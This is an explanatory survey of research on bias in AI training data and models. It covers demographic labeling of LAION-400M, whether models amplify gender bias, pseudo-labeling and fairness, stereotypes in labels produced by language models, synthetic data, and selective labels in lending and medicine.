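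Steed and Caliskan believe their models learned from how ImageNet portrays people. They did not count those portrayals but cited another study, which found that in OpenImages, a similar collection from the same photo-sharing site, women appeared more often in homes and hotels and men more often on construction sites.

### Labeling the people in LAION-400M

Connecting a model's associations with its own training data requires knowing who appears in that data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically annotated the people in almost all of this large image-caption dataset. About 9% of the original images were no longer online, which left 375.7 million pairs.

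They first ran a detector that drew a box around each person it found, producing 277 million boxes. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because software could not reliably judge sex in pictures that small, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A person checked 200 images and found that the detector was right in 82.5%, had drawn a box around something that was not a person in 10%, and had missed someone in 7.5%.

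For sex, three existing vision-language models labeled 3 million sample boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and ran it on the full set. For race and ethnicity, they found images whose captions contained words, such as country names, linked to each of seven groups. They kept only unanimous labels and trained a second classifier. All these labels are machine classifications of people's appearance, which may differ from how those people identify.

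Two people then independently labeled 648 images and had no trouble telling those the classifier called "male" from those it called "female". Most disagreements about sex were over images where the classifier had chosen male or female and a person chose "unclear" or "mixed". In some of these images, the classifier had apparently relied on clothing because the body was mostly hidden.

Race and ethnicity were harder. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

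κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance would produce. If two people agree on 70% of images and chance accounts for 15%, kappa is about 0.65. The average kappa between the people and the classifier was 0.638, and between the two people it was 0.654. The classifier therefore disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other, which suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from the categories. Confusion was common among White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian people.

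Men made up about 42% of the boxes and women 35%. White people made up about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Race or ethnicity was unclear in more than half of all boxes, so White people were a majority of the rest.

### Crime words, sentiment and topics

Girrbach and colleagues next collected every image whose caption contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the dataset. They left out images with mixed or unclear labels.

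| Group | Change in share among crime-word captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so Middle Eastern people had about three times their usual share. The person in a picture captioned with crime words might be a police officer, a victim or an actor rather than someone accused of a crime. A model that learns from co-occurrence may still link the person's group with those words, because its training task doesn't require it to identify who did what.

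The figure for Middle Eastern people may be unreliable. People often confused this group with others, and the classifier learned from images the researchers found through place names. If the classifier treats a war-damaged street as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, it will overstate the link. The researchers did not test for this, but it would be similar to guessing sex from clothing.

Captions also differed in tone. Among non-neutral captions, a standard word-scoring program rated 33% of those for men as negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people.

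To find broader themes, the team had a model write a new description of each person and computed the PMI between groups and topics. PMI was high between Middle Eastern men and firearms and the military, between Black women and poverty and hunger, and between White women and beauty pageants and flowers. The model's own associations may also have influenced these results, since it wrote the descriptions.

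### From the data to the models

Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to test whether concepts that appear mostly with women in the data are also associated with women in models. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only women or only men, and the data score was the share that showed only women.

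The score for a CLIP model was the word's average similarity to pictures of women minus its average similarity to pictures of men, in standard deviations. The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict the model scores from the data scores. For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from that dataset, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other sources. They saw similar patterns across 12 CLIP models. A second list of words, with more general adjectives, gave weaker correlations.

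The researchers ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They prompted two versions with "A picture of a" followed by each word, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and measured the share of women in the resulting images. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both versions had trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that the researchers expected to resemble LAION-400M, so the test did not compare the models with their exact training data.

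Girrbach and colleagues summarize the results by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That phrase is easy to misread. R² is

1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a concept's score in the model, ŷ is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average score. It measures how much of the *variation between concepts* the line predicts. An R² of 0.64 means that the data are a good guide to which words lean more female than others. It does not mean that 64% of the bias came from the data and the rest from elsewhere.

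R² also cannot show whether a model enlarged the bias. Suppose women make up 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the images for four occupations, and a model draws women 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the time. R² is 1, but the fitted line has a slope of 2, and every occupation is twice as far from an even split as it was in the data. A model that drew women 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% of the time would also have an R² of 1, although it would show fewer women in every occupation than the data does. For CLIP, even the slope would not reveal amplification, because CLIP's scores are in standard deviations and the data's are percentages.

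The fit also does not prove that this collection caused the model's associations. Most sailors in photographs, novels and fleets are men, so a model trained on a different collection might rank the words similarly. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a part of CLIP that OpenAI trained on unpublished data, and some of the associations could come from that data. Changing the data and retraining the model would test the cause directly.

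The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White, so the strong fits concern sex only. The crime-word figures show a skew in the captions, but the study does not establish that the models learned it.

### Do models amplify bias?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined the question that R² leaves open. They started with the usual measure of bias amplification. If women make up T percent of the training images for an occupation and G percent of the generated ones, amplification is

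A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

In one example, 25% of the training images for "engineer" show women, but only 10% of the generated ones do. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" compares gender ratios in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images and generated images for 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". The generated images were more skewed by an average of 12.57 percentage points. This is puzzling because training pushes a model to match its data. The paper attributes most of the gap to differences between the prompts and the training captions.

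People tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. In training images of mechanics, captions stated the person's sex for 68% of women and 30% of men. If a set of 500 images showed 100 women and 400 men, removing those whose captions stated a sex would leave 32 women and 280 men, reducing the share of women from 20% to about 10%. The prompt "mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a model that matched the remaining images exactly would appear to have halved the share of women. For engineers, women made up 10% of both the generated images and the training images whose captions did not state a sex.

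Seshadri and colleagues repeated the measurement with more comparable texts:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any training caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a sex | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state a sex | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

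The last figure is small partly because many captions specify whether to draw a man or a woman. Without those captions it was 2.05, which is still small.

Some amplification remained. With similar captions that don't state a sex, it was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of", and nobody has explained the difference. The matching method could also hide some amplification. A language model chose the similar captions, and if it rates captions about men as closer to the word "engineer", its choices would make the training data look more male than it is. The researchers acknowledge that this model may be biased.

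The result weakens the claim that training itself exaggerates stereotypes, but a user who asks for an engineer without mentioning sex still gets a woman one time in ten, although one in four engineers in the training data is a woman. Developers could reduce that gap by rewriting training captions to resemble real requests, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Girrbach and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion has the same mismatch, because it compared short prompts with all captions that contained the word.

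### The same dispute in language models

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues made a similar comparison for text in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024). They used OLMo 7B, a language model whose developers published its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents and counted words for men and women in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, and "homemaker" leaned furthest, at 84.8%.

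Thaler and colleagues then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Its output correlated strongly with the corpus but was more skewed. On average, occupations were 25 points from an even split in the corpus and 35 points from one in the output. They conclude that the model amplifies the bias.

Seshadri and colleagues' objection applies here too. The openings never state a sex, while the corpus counts include every sentence that does, such as one about "the first female engineer" at a firm. The counting rules also differed, because the researchers counted individual words in the corpus but discarded any output that mentioned both sexes. If 70% of gendered words are male and each output contains two chosen independently, 49% of outputs are all male and 9% are all female, so 84% of the remaining outputs are male. In actual outputs, the pronouns usually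 refer to the same person, which makes the effect smaller. The study is good evidence that the model follows the associations in its corpus, but weaker evidence that it exaggerates them.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined when models acquire these associations. It tested saved copies of two open models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, from successive points in training. For pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, one stereotyped and one not, it recorded which sentence each copy assigned a higher probability.

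They also calculated PMI in samples of each model's own corpus, counting two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For a pair of sentences that call Italy a country of lazy or diligent people, they subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy". After adjusting for word frequency and sentence length, they checked whether the models showed stronger stereotyped preferences on pairs with larger differences.

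The correlation across sentence pairs was absent at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onward it was positive and statistically significant in both models and on both sets of sentences. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotyped preferences rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, as the model got better at predicting ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model learns both from the same word patterns. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, since a model learns many things early, but the correlation is more direct evidence that the preferences come from the corpus.

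Raw scores can mislead when they are compared with 50%, the point at which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence half the time and which researchers often treat as neutral. Before training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the pairs about gender and 21% of those about religion, presumably because of chance differences in wording and length. By step 20,000, these figures had risen to 63% and 41%. The religion score was still below 50%, so it looked anti-stereotyped even though it had moved 20 points toward the stereotype.

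Chance also affects bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Overall scores on one set of sentences varied by about 4 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, which were based on only 72 sentence pairs, varied by 19 points. A single model is therefore poor evidence of how a corpus affects a narrow kind of bias. Later training on instructions and human preferences left most of the associations in place, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports the same for occupational stereotypes.

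A pattern in a corpus does not always reappear in models in the same form. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) counted words for men and women near the names of 62 urban places in C4. Women appeared disproportionately with private spaces and men with public ones. Six language models linked women with kitchens and beauty salons and men with garages and sports fields, but only one significantly associated women with private spaces overall. C4 is not the only source of these models' training data, and Su and colleagues say their comparison shows trends, not causes.

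### Indirect co-occurrence

All these counts measure how often a group and a concept appear together, but a model can also connect them through a third term. Suppose a corpus often mentions women with aprons and aprons with bakers, but never mentions a baker's sex. A next-word model learns similar internal representations for words that appear in similar contexts, so its representation of "baker" may become more like that of "woman" even if no sentence contains both words. The PMI of "baker" and "she" would not reflect this indirect association.

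Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect co-occurrence as one possible reason their straight-line fit leaves 30–40% of the variation unexplained. Fitting a curve instead improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. They have not yet measured indirect links, which would require following associations from word to word through hundreds of millions of captions.

Merely mentioning a stereotyped concept can change which gender a language model assigns to a person. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine language models with sentences that each mentioned a concept stereotypically linked to one sex, then asked for the likely gender of the person described. In some sentences the person had nothing to do with the concept, such as someone walking past a ballet school. In these sentences, concepts linked to women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across concepts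 linked to either sex, the average shift toward the stereotyped gender was 73% as large as when the person actively engaged with the concept.

The experiment did not examine training data, so it does not show whether the models learned these links directly or through other words. The results suggest that balancing the pronouns around "baker" might not be enough, because the word "apron" elsewhere in the sentence could still affect the answer.

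## How machine-assigned labels spread errors unevenly

Training a model to sort comments into toxic and harmless ones requires labels. When people have labeled only a few comments, developers often use a model to label the rest. In semi-supervised learning, these machine-assigned labels are called pseudo-labels.

### Pseudo-labeling step by step

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the few records that people have labeled.
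2. Run it on the unlabeled records. For each one, it gives every possible label a probability, such as 70% toxic and 30% harmless.
3. Turn these probabilities into pseudo-labels. Developers may keep them as they are, "sharpen" them by moving the likeliest label toward 100%, or drop records whose top probability is below a cutoff such as 0.9.
4. Retrain on the human labels and pseudo-labels together.

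Many methods repeat steps 2 to 4 throughout training. MixMatch, for example, averages the model's predictions for several altered copies of each image, then sharpens the average. Another method, UDA, trains the model to make the same prediction for a record and its altered copy. UDA has no explicit pseudo-labels, but Zhu and colleagues show that the prediction for the copy acts as one.

Suppose the first model labels 90% of one group's records correctly and 60% of another's, and each group has 1,000 unlabeled records. Without a confidence cutoff, the first group gets 100 wrong labels and the second gets 400, and retraining uses all 500 as if they were correct.

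When one model labels the training data for another, consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. If the first model labels harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, the second can learn to do the same. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, the correct ones can outweigh them, so the second model won't necessarily copy every mistake.

A cutoff removes some errors but also changes each group's share of the data. Suppose it keeps 800 records from the first group, 40 of them mislabeled, and 300 from the second, 60 of them mislabeled. The second group's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, but its share of the pseudo-labeled records falls from half to 27%.

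### An error bound

Zhu and colleagues express this reasoning as a limit on the error rate. Their analysis considers one group at a time and a single round of labeling. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained model's error rate R on new records satisfies

R ≤ η̄ + P(Ỹ ≠ Ỹ*) + √(2 log(4/δ)/N).

- η̄ is the expected share of wrong labels in the combined training data. It equals η̄′ × N_U/N, where η̄′ is the first model's error rate, N_U is the number of unlabeled records and N is the number of all records.
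- Ỹ is a label drawn at random according to the training label's probabilities, and Ỹ* is the likeliest label. For a pseudo-label of 70% toxic, the two differ 30% of the time. Full sharpening reduces this term to zero.
- The last term allows for an unlucky sample and shrinks as N grows. δ is the chance that the bound fails, such as 0.05.

For a model trained only on the N_L human-labeled records, the bound is √(2 log(4/δ)/N_L), plus a term for records whose correct label is uncertain. Pseudo-labeling therefore reduces the sampling term but adds wrong labels.

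In the example, suppose each group also has 50 human-labeled records, no record's correct label is uncertain, δ is 0.05 and the pseudo-labels are fully sharpened:

| | Group with 90% accuracy | Group with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with human labels only | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Share of wrong labels, η̄ | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Sampling term with all records | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bound with pseudo-labels | 0.19 | 0.47 |

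The bound improves for the first group and worsens for the second, although both have the same amount of data. Zhu and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer and the poor sometimes get poorer.

### The benefit ratio

To measure the effect in real models, Zhu and colleagues define a group's benefit ratio as

(semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (fully supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy).

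The baseline model trains only on the few human labels, and the fully supervised model trains on correct labels for every record. Suppose a group's accuracy is 90% at baseline, 93% with pseudo-labels and 95% with full supervision. Its benefit ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, meaning pseudo-labels produced 60% of the accuracy gain that full labeling would have. If another group's accuracies are 60%, 57% and 80%, its ratio is −3/20, or −0.15, meaning pseudo-labeling made the model less accurate for that group.

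Zhu and colleagues consider a method fair if every group has the same ratio. Researchers can calculate this ratio exactly only on a fully labeled dataset, where they hide some of the labels from the model. A developer who lacks those labels would have to guess the fully supervised accuracy.

### Results for images, questions and toxic comments

The first tests treated each class as a group. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MixMatch with 25 labels per class steadily improved the already high accuracy on automobiles, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When five classes had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell below its baseline. With 20 labels for each of five classes and 10 for each of the others, accuracy fell on two classes under MixMatch and on four under UDA.

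The CIFAR-100 experiment more closely resembles the problem of missing group labels. The researchers trained models to recognize 20 broad classes, then measured accuracy on 100 narrower classes whose labels were not used in training. Some of the narrower classes had negative benefit ratios. In Yahoo Answers, which involved sorting questions by topic, topics with higher baseline accuracy generally benefited more, and some of those with the lowest had ratios close to zero.

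The Jigsaw data consist of online comments that people have labeled as toxic or not, along with the identities each comment mentions. The groups are therefore the people mentioned, who may not be the people who wrote the comments. The table gives benefit ratios in percent for four training setups. "Balanced" means each of the eight groups had equal weight.

| Comments | 400 labels, unbalanced | 400 labels, labeled data balanced | 400 labels, all data balanced | More labels, all data balanced |
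|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian | 24.71 | 28.18 | 28.57 | 13.04 |
| Toxic, Black | 21.76 | 20.00 | 0.00 | 25.00 |
| Toxic, Latino | 28.21 | 25.23 | 11.11 | 7.69 |
| Toxic, White | −9.57 | 33.93 | 40.63 | 24.00 |
| Not toxic, Asian | 27.27 | 14.33 | 15.38 | 3.85 |
| Not toxic, Black | −8.33 | −11.29 | 14.29 | 10.71 |
| Not toxic, Latino | −13.82 | −10.37 | 6.90 | 16.67 |
| Not toxic, White | 29.47 | 3.70 | −7.41 | 20.00 |
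| Standard deviation | 19.28 | 17.29 | 15.29 | 7.64 |

The three negative ratios in the first column fit a pattern. Pseudo-labeling helped the model catch more toxic comments that mention Black or Latino people, but also made it flag more harmless ones. For comments that mention White people, it caught fewer toxic ones and flagged fewer harmless ones. This is consistent with the model becoming more likely to call a comment toxic when it mentioned Black or Latino people, and less likely when it mentioned White people.

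In the last column, the spread has fallen from 19.28 to 7.64 points and no ratio is negative. It is unclear how many labels this took, because the main table lists 800, double the original number, but the appendix lists a spread of 7.64 for 1,200 labels and 11.69 for 800. Balancing all the data also requires knowing the group and target label of every "unlabeled" record, which the researchers acknowledge is impractical.

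Some of the ratios became more equal because the highest ones fell. The accuracy results are more reassuring because average accuracy rose from 66.71% to 73.50% between the first and last setups, while the standard deviation across the eight groups fell from 25.64 to 6.86 points. Much of this improvement probably came from the additional human labels, which also improve the baseline model.

### Weak points in the argument

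One upper bound can be higher than another even when the true error is lower. In the worked example, the second group's bound rose from 42% to 47%, but its error rate could have fallen from 40% to 30%, because the bound only makes error rates above 47% unlikely. Zhu and colleagues argue that their bounds are about equally tight, but this assumes that the retrained model reproduces nearly all its pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones. They acknowledge that methods that relabel the data repeatedly may correct early mistakes, and that some weak classes did benefit in their tests.

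The sampling term is also too optimistic. The proof uses an inequality that holds for a model chosen before anyone sees the data, whereas training picks the model that fits the data best. A rigorous bound would need another term for the model's flexibility, and the paper mentions a standard technique for adding one.

The benefit ratio can give a different impression from the accuracy gap. Suppose pseudo-labels raise one group's accuracy from 90% to 93%, out of a possible 95%, and another's from 60% to 65%, out of a possible 85%. The benefit ratios are 0.6 and 0.2, so the first group seems to have benefited more, yet the accuracy gap has narrowed from 30 points to 28.

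The ratio is also unstable when full supervision would barely improve accuracy. If full supervision would raise a group's accuracy from 94% to only 95%, the ratio is 0.5 when semi-supervised accuracy is 94.5% and −0.5 when it is 93.5%. The balanced Jigsaw data had about 142 test comments per group, so one more misclassified comment lowers a group's accuracy by 0.7 points and would lower the ratio in this example by 0.7.

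This may have happened when the researchers grouped Jigsaw comments by gender instead of race. In the unbalanced setup, accuracy varied less between gender groups than between racial groups (12.90 versus 25.64 points), but benefit ratios varied much more (88.52 versus 19.28 points).

### When unlabeled data make a model fairer

Other researchers have used pseudo-labels to reduce bias. Noroozi, Mojab and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks*, proposed a method called SSFair, which trains a model to minimize

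αJ_C + (1 − α)J_F + β‖Θ‖.

J_C measures prediction errors on human labels and on pseudo-labels that pass a confidence cutoff of 0.99. J_F measures unfairness, such as the gap in favorable predictions between men and women. α sets the balance between the two. The last term keeps the model's parameters, Θ, small.

A test of SSFair used Adult, a dataset of 45,222 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000. With only 100 target labels, adding more unlabeled records reduced the gap between men and women and raised accuracy. At the same level of fairness, SSFair was more accurate than an earlier method that trained only on the labeled records, especially when labels were scarcest.

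Unlabeled records may help SSFair because they still include each person's sex. Demographic parity requires no target labels, so the method can use every record to measure the gap between the sexes and reduce it. Noroozi and colleagues suggest instead that unlabeled records help because they contain no biased labels. This is less likely, because the pseudo-labels come from a model trained on the human labels and can inherit their bias.

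In *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give a condition under which unlabeled data reduce discrimination. Their method gives similar records similar labels, then retrains the model under a limit on unfairness and repeats both steps. More data reduce variance, which is how much the model would change if it had trained on a different sample, but machine-assigned labels add noise, meaning wrong labels. According to their analysis, discrimination falls if the drop in variance is at least as large as the difference between groups in added noise.

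On records of Titanic passengers, the gap in predicted survival between men and women was about 0.08 with one method, compared with 0.11 with a supervised method of equal accuracy. On bank records, the gap in error rates between age groups was about 0.045 with the first method, compared with 0.06 with the supervised one.

The method did much worse when it used only machine-assigned labels to equalize error rates. At the strictest setting, the gap in error rates on the bank records was 0.18, compared with 0.09 when the limit relied on human labels. On the Titanic records, it was 0.40, compared with 0.03. Measuring errors requires correct answers, so checking a model against its own pseudo-labels misses many of its mistakes.

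These results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues, who tested methods designed only for accuracy, whereas SSFair and the 2020 method were given each person's group and included fairness in the training goal. In all three studies, the unlabeled records closely resembled the labeled ones because the researchers chose at random which labels to hide. A bank that never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid cannot be sure that its unlabeled records resemble its labeled ones.

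Unlabeled data can also improve fairness without machine-assigned target labels. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Vakali and colleagues, 2024) found that self-supervised pretraining, which requires no pseudo-labels, improved fairness by up to 30%. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) used a model to supply speakers' genders instead of the target labels. Training with those gender labels cut the gap in true positive rates by 28.78%.

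### Balancing the pseudo-labels

Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, tried a simpler remedy for software that classifies faces as male or female, where the target label is also the group label. They started with an existing model, which correctly classified 97.94% of the men but only 48.61% of the women in a test on 2,504 faces, mostly of East Asian people.

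The researchers then had the model label FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups, and retrained it on the predictions that passed a cutoff of 0.9. Some versions also used equal numbers of "male" and "female" pseudo-labels:

| Training | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.94% | 48.61% |
| One round, not balanced | 93.46% | 65.37% |
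| Repeated rounds, not balanced | 97.35% | 54.12% |
| Repeated rounds, balanced | 82.37% | 77.26% |

The women's accuracy improved even without balancing, so a group with a poor baseline does not always lose accuracy. This gain was smaller with the repeated rounds than with the single round. Balancing reduced the gap between men and women to about 5 points, but roughly a third of the reduction came from lower accuracy for men.

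When the unlabeled pictures showed only East Asian women, balancing lowered the women's accuracy from 74.60% to 44.10%. Every "male" pseudo-label in such a set is wrong, so requiring equal numbers of "male" and "female" pseudo-labels makes half of them wrong. However, with a different pseudo-labeling method that adjusts its cutoff during training, balancing raised the women's accuracy on the same pictures from 36.01% to 60.30%. Balancing is therefore risky when a developer doesn't know roughly who is in the unlabeled data.

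### Large language models as annotators

A large language model can label data from written instructions, without labeled examples. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a typical use, in which a "teacher" model sorted unlabeled text into seven categories of hazard and a smaller "student" model learned from its labels. The developers labeled their test data separately, because a test set labeled by the teacher would only measure how closely the student's labels matched the teacher's. A student that copied the teacher's mistakes about a dialect would lose no points for them on such a test.

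The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the combined labels of several language models matched classifiers trained on human labels. Labels that work well on average can still be less accurate for some groups than for others.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, looked for such differences in 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 confrontational or frustrated messages in standard American English, then reworded each in African American English without changing what it said. The models answered yes-or-no questions about every version. The table shows how much more or less often they said yes to the African American English version:

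| Judgment | Average difference, in points | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

If the last row held for 1,000 such messages in each dialect, African American English would receive about 91 more "toxic" labels. A model trained on these labels could learn the difference because the dialect is visible in the text. Ceccon and colleagues found wrong labels most damaging in such cases. However, Törnberg did not train a model on the labels, and 20 constructed message pairs cannot represent everything people write in the dialect.

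Changing only a person's name had much smaller effects than changing the dialect. Compared with White names, Black names raised the rate of "aggressive" labels by an average of 1.2 points and the rate of "hireable" labels by 3.1 points. The dialect lowered the "hireable" rate by 30.5 points. A developer who checked for hiring bias only by swapping names would conclude that the models slightly favored Black applicants.

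*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from three language models with those of human annotators on four tasks and found no clear bias toward annotators of any gender, race or level of education. Where a model agreed significantly more with one group than another, the probabilities of agreement were only between 0.46 and 0.55. These results need not contradict the earlier findings, because this study measured whose opinions the labels matched, while Törnberg measured whose writing received worse labels. A model could agree equally often with Black and White annotators and still rate one dialect as more toxic.

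### Synthetic training data

Language models can write training examples as well as label them. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), a small language model was trained on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. It then wrote new biographies, trained on them and repeated the process for five rounds. In one version, it completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

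After each round, the model had to choose between two professions for real biographies it had not seen, and the researchers scored the gap in true positive rates between men and women. A higher score means a larger gap:

| Round | Completing biographies | Writing from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 |
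| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities collapse. The first round of completed biographies supports this, since the gap widened while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed (from 42.14 to 41.97). The second version is less clear because its gap nearly returned to its starting value. By then the model chose the right profession only 71.66% of the time, down from 80.05%, so the smaller gap may partly reflect worse overall performance. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model in each round, the fifth-round scores were 17.92 and 18.90. The results come from one model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

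Developers can also use synthetic data to fill gaps. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on hate speech aimed at different groups. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most hateful text and raises few false alarms. The classifier scored 89.6% on text about religion and 78.3% on text about sexuality. Among narrower groups, it scored lowest on text about straight people (63.5%) and men (73.8%), so its low scores were not limited to text about minorities.

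The team then had eight language models write statements about 34 groups and selected 67,000 of them, balanced across groups, as training data. Detectors trained on this set got better at recognizing hate speech against groups for which they had previously performed poorly. Training on all 34 groups improved detection for these groups more than training on data about a single group did.

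## When outcomes are recorded only for some people

A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. A hospital confirms a disease only in patients whom doctors test, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. In each case, an earlier decision determines who has a target label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that people with known outcomes are not a random sample, which makes it hard to tell whether a model would decide better than a judge. The pseudo-labeling experiments in the previous section avoided this problem by hiding labels at random.

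A developer who drops people with missing outcomes is left with a selected sample. Counting those people as negatives instead, for example by recording every untested patient as healthy, mislabels any who are ill.

### Dropping people without outcomes

Whether dropping people does harm depends on why the outcomes are missing. Write X for a person's recorded features, Y = 1 for repayment and T = 1 for a recorded outcome. If a bank approved loans using only the features in X, then

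Pr(Y = 1 | X, T = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | X),

so approved applicants are a fair guide to rejected ones with the same record. The model may still do badly on kinds of applicants whom the bank almost never approved.

The equation fails if loan officers also used information that isn't in the data. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records, and an officer interviews them all. The officer approves 500, of whom 90% repay, and rejects 500, of whom 60% would have repaid. A model trained on the approved applicants predicts a 90% repayment rate for everyone with that record, but the true rate is 75%, and more data from the same officer would not correct the error.

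The error can favor either group. If officers require Green applicants to make a better impression than Blue ones, approved Green applicants will tend to repay more often than approved Blue applicants with the same records. A model trained only on approved applicants would then overrate the Green group.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, found a similar distortion in records of 54,746 British women up to age 45. About half had a mammogram within ten years. Among those women, the rate of breast cancer rose and then fell with age, although the risk is known to increase with age. Britain invites women for routine screening only from age 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at higher risk than those who don't.

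### Counting untested people as healthy

Many medical datasets treat untested patients as healthy. Some definitions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, require a blood culture, so a patient without one counts as negative. Developers also worry that a model trained only on tested patients would work only for that small fraction of patients.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examine what happens when doctors test some groups more than others. They call a difference in testing rates "disparate censorship", and use "undertesting" for cases where doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. In the invented example below, doctors test 80% of group A and 40% of group B, without regard to who is ill:

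| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 800 | 400 |
| Ill and tested | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded prevalence, with untested people as healthy | 8% | 4% |
| Prevalence among tested people | 10% | 10% |

The disease is equally common in both groups, but the records make it look twice as common in group A. Dropping the untested people would give the right answer here, because whether people were tested did not depend on whether they were ill.

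A model that can tell the groups apart would learn risks of 8% and 4%. If the hospital then tested only patients with a predicted risk above 5%, it would stop testing group B, and the next dataset would contain even fewer of that group's cases. A model that could not tell the groups apart would predict 6% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

Unequal testing doesn't always make a model less accurate for one group. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. They proved that even when one group is undertested, no gap in AUC is expected if the groups have the same features and the same link between features and disease.

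Gaps can appear when one group is at higher risk. In simulations, the gap widened as doctors missed more cases in the higher-risk group. When they missed cases in the lower-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when nearly all of that group's cases went unrecorded. Gaps can also appear when symptoms differ between groups. If doctors choose whom to test for a heart attack by symptoms typical of men, they will miss high-risk women with other symptoms, and the model will rank those women too low.

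In MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records, Black patients had significantly lower testing rates than White patients for seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. Chang and colleagues note that this does not prove undertesting, because the comparison covered all admissions rather than patients at equal risk.

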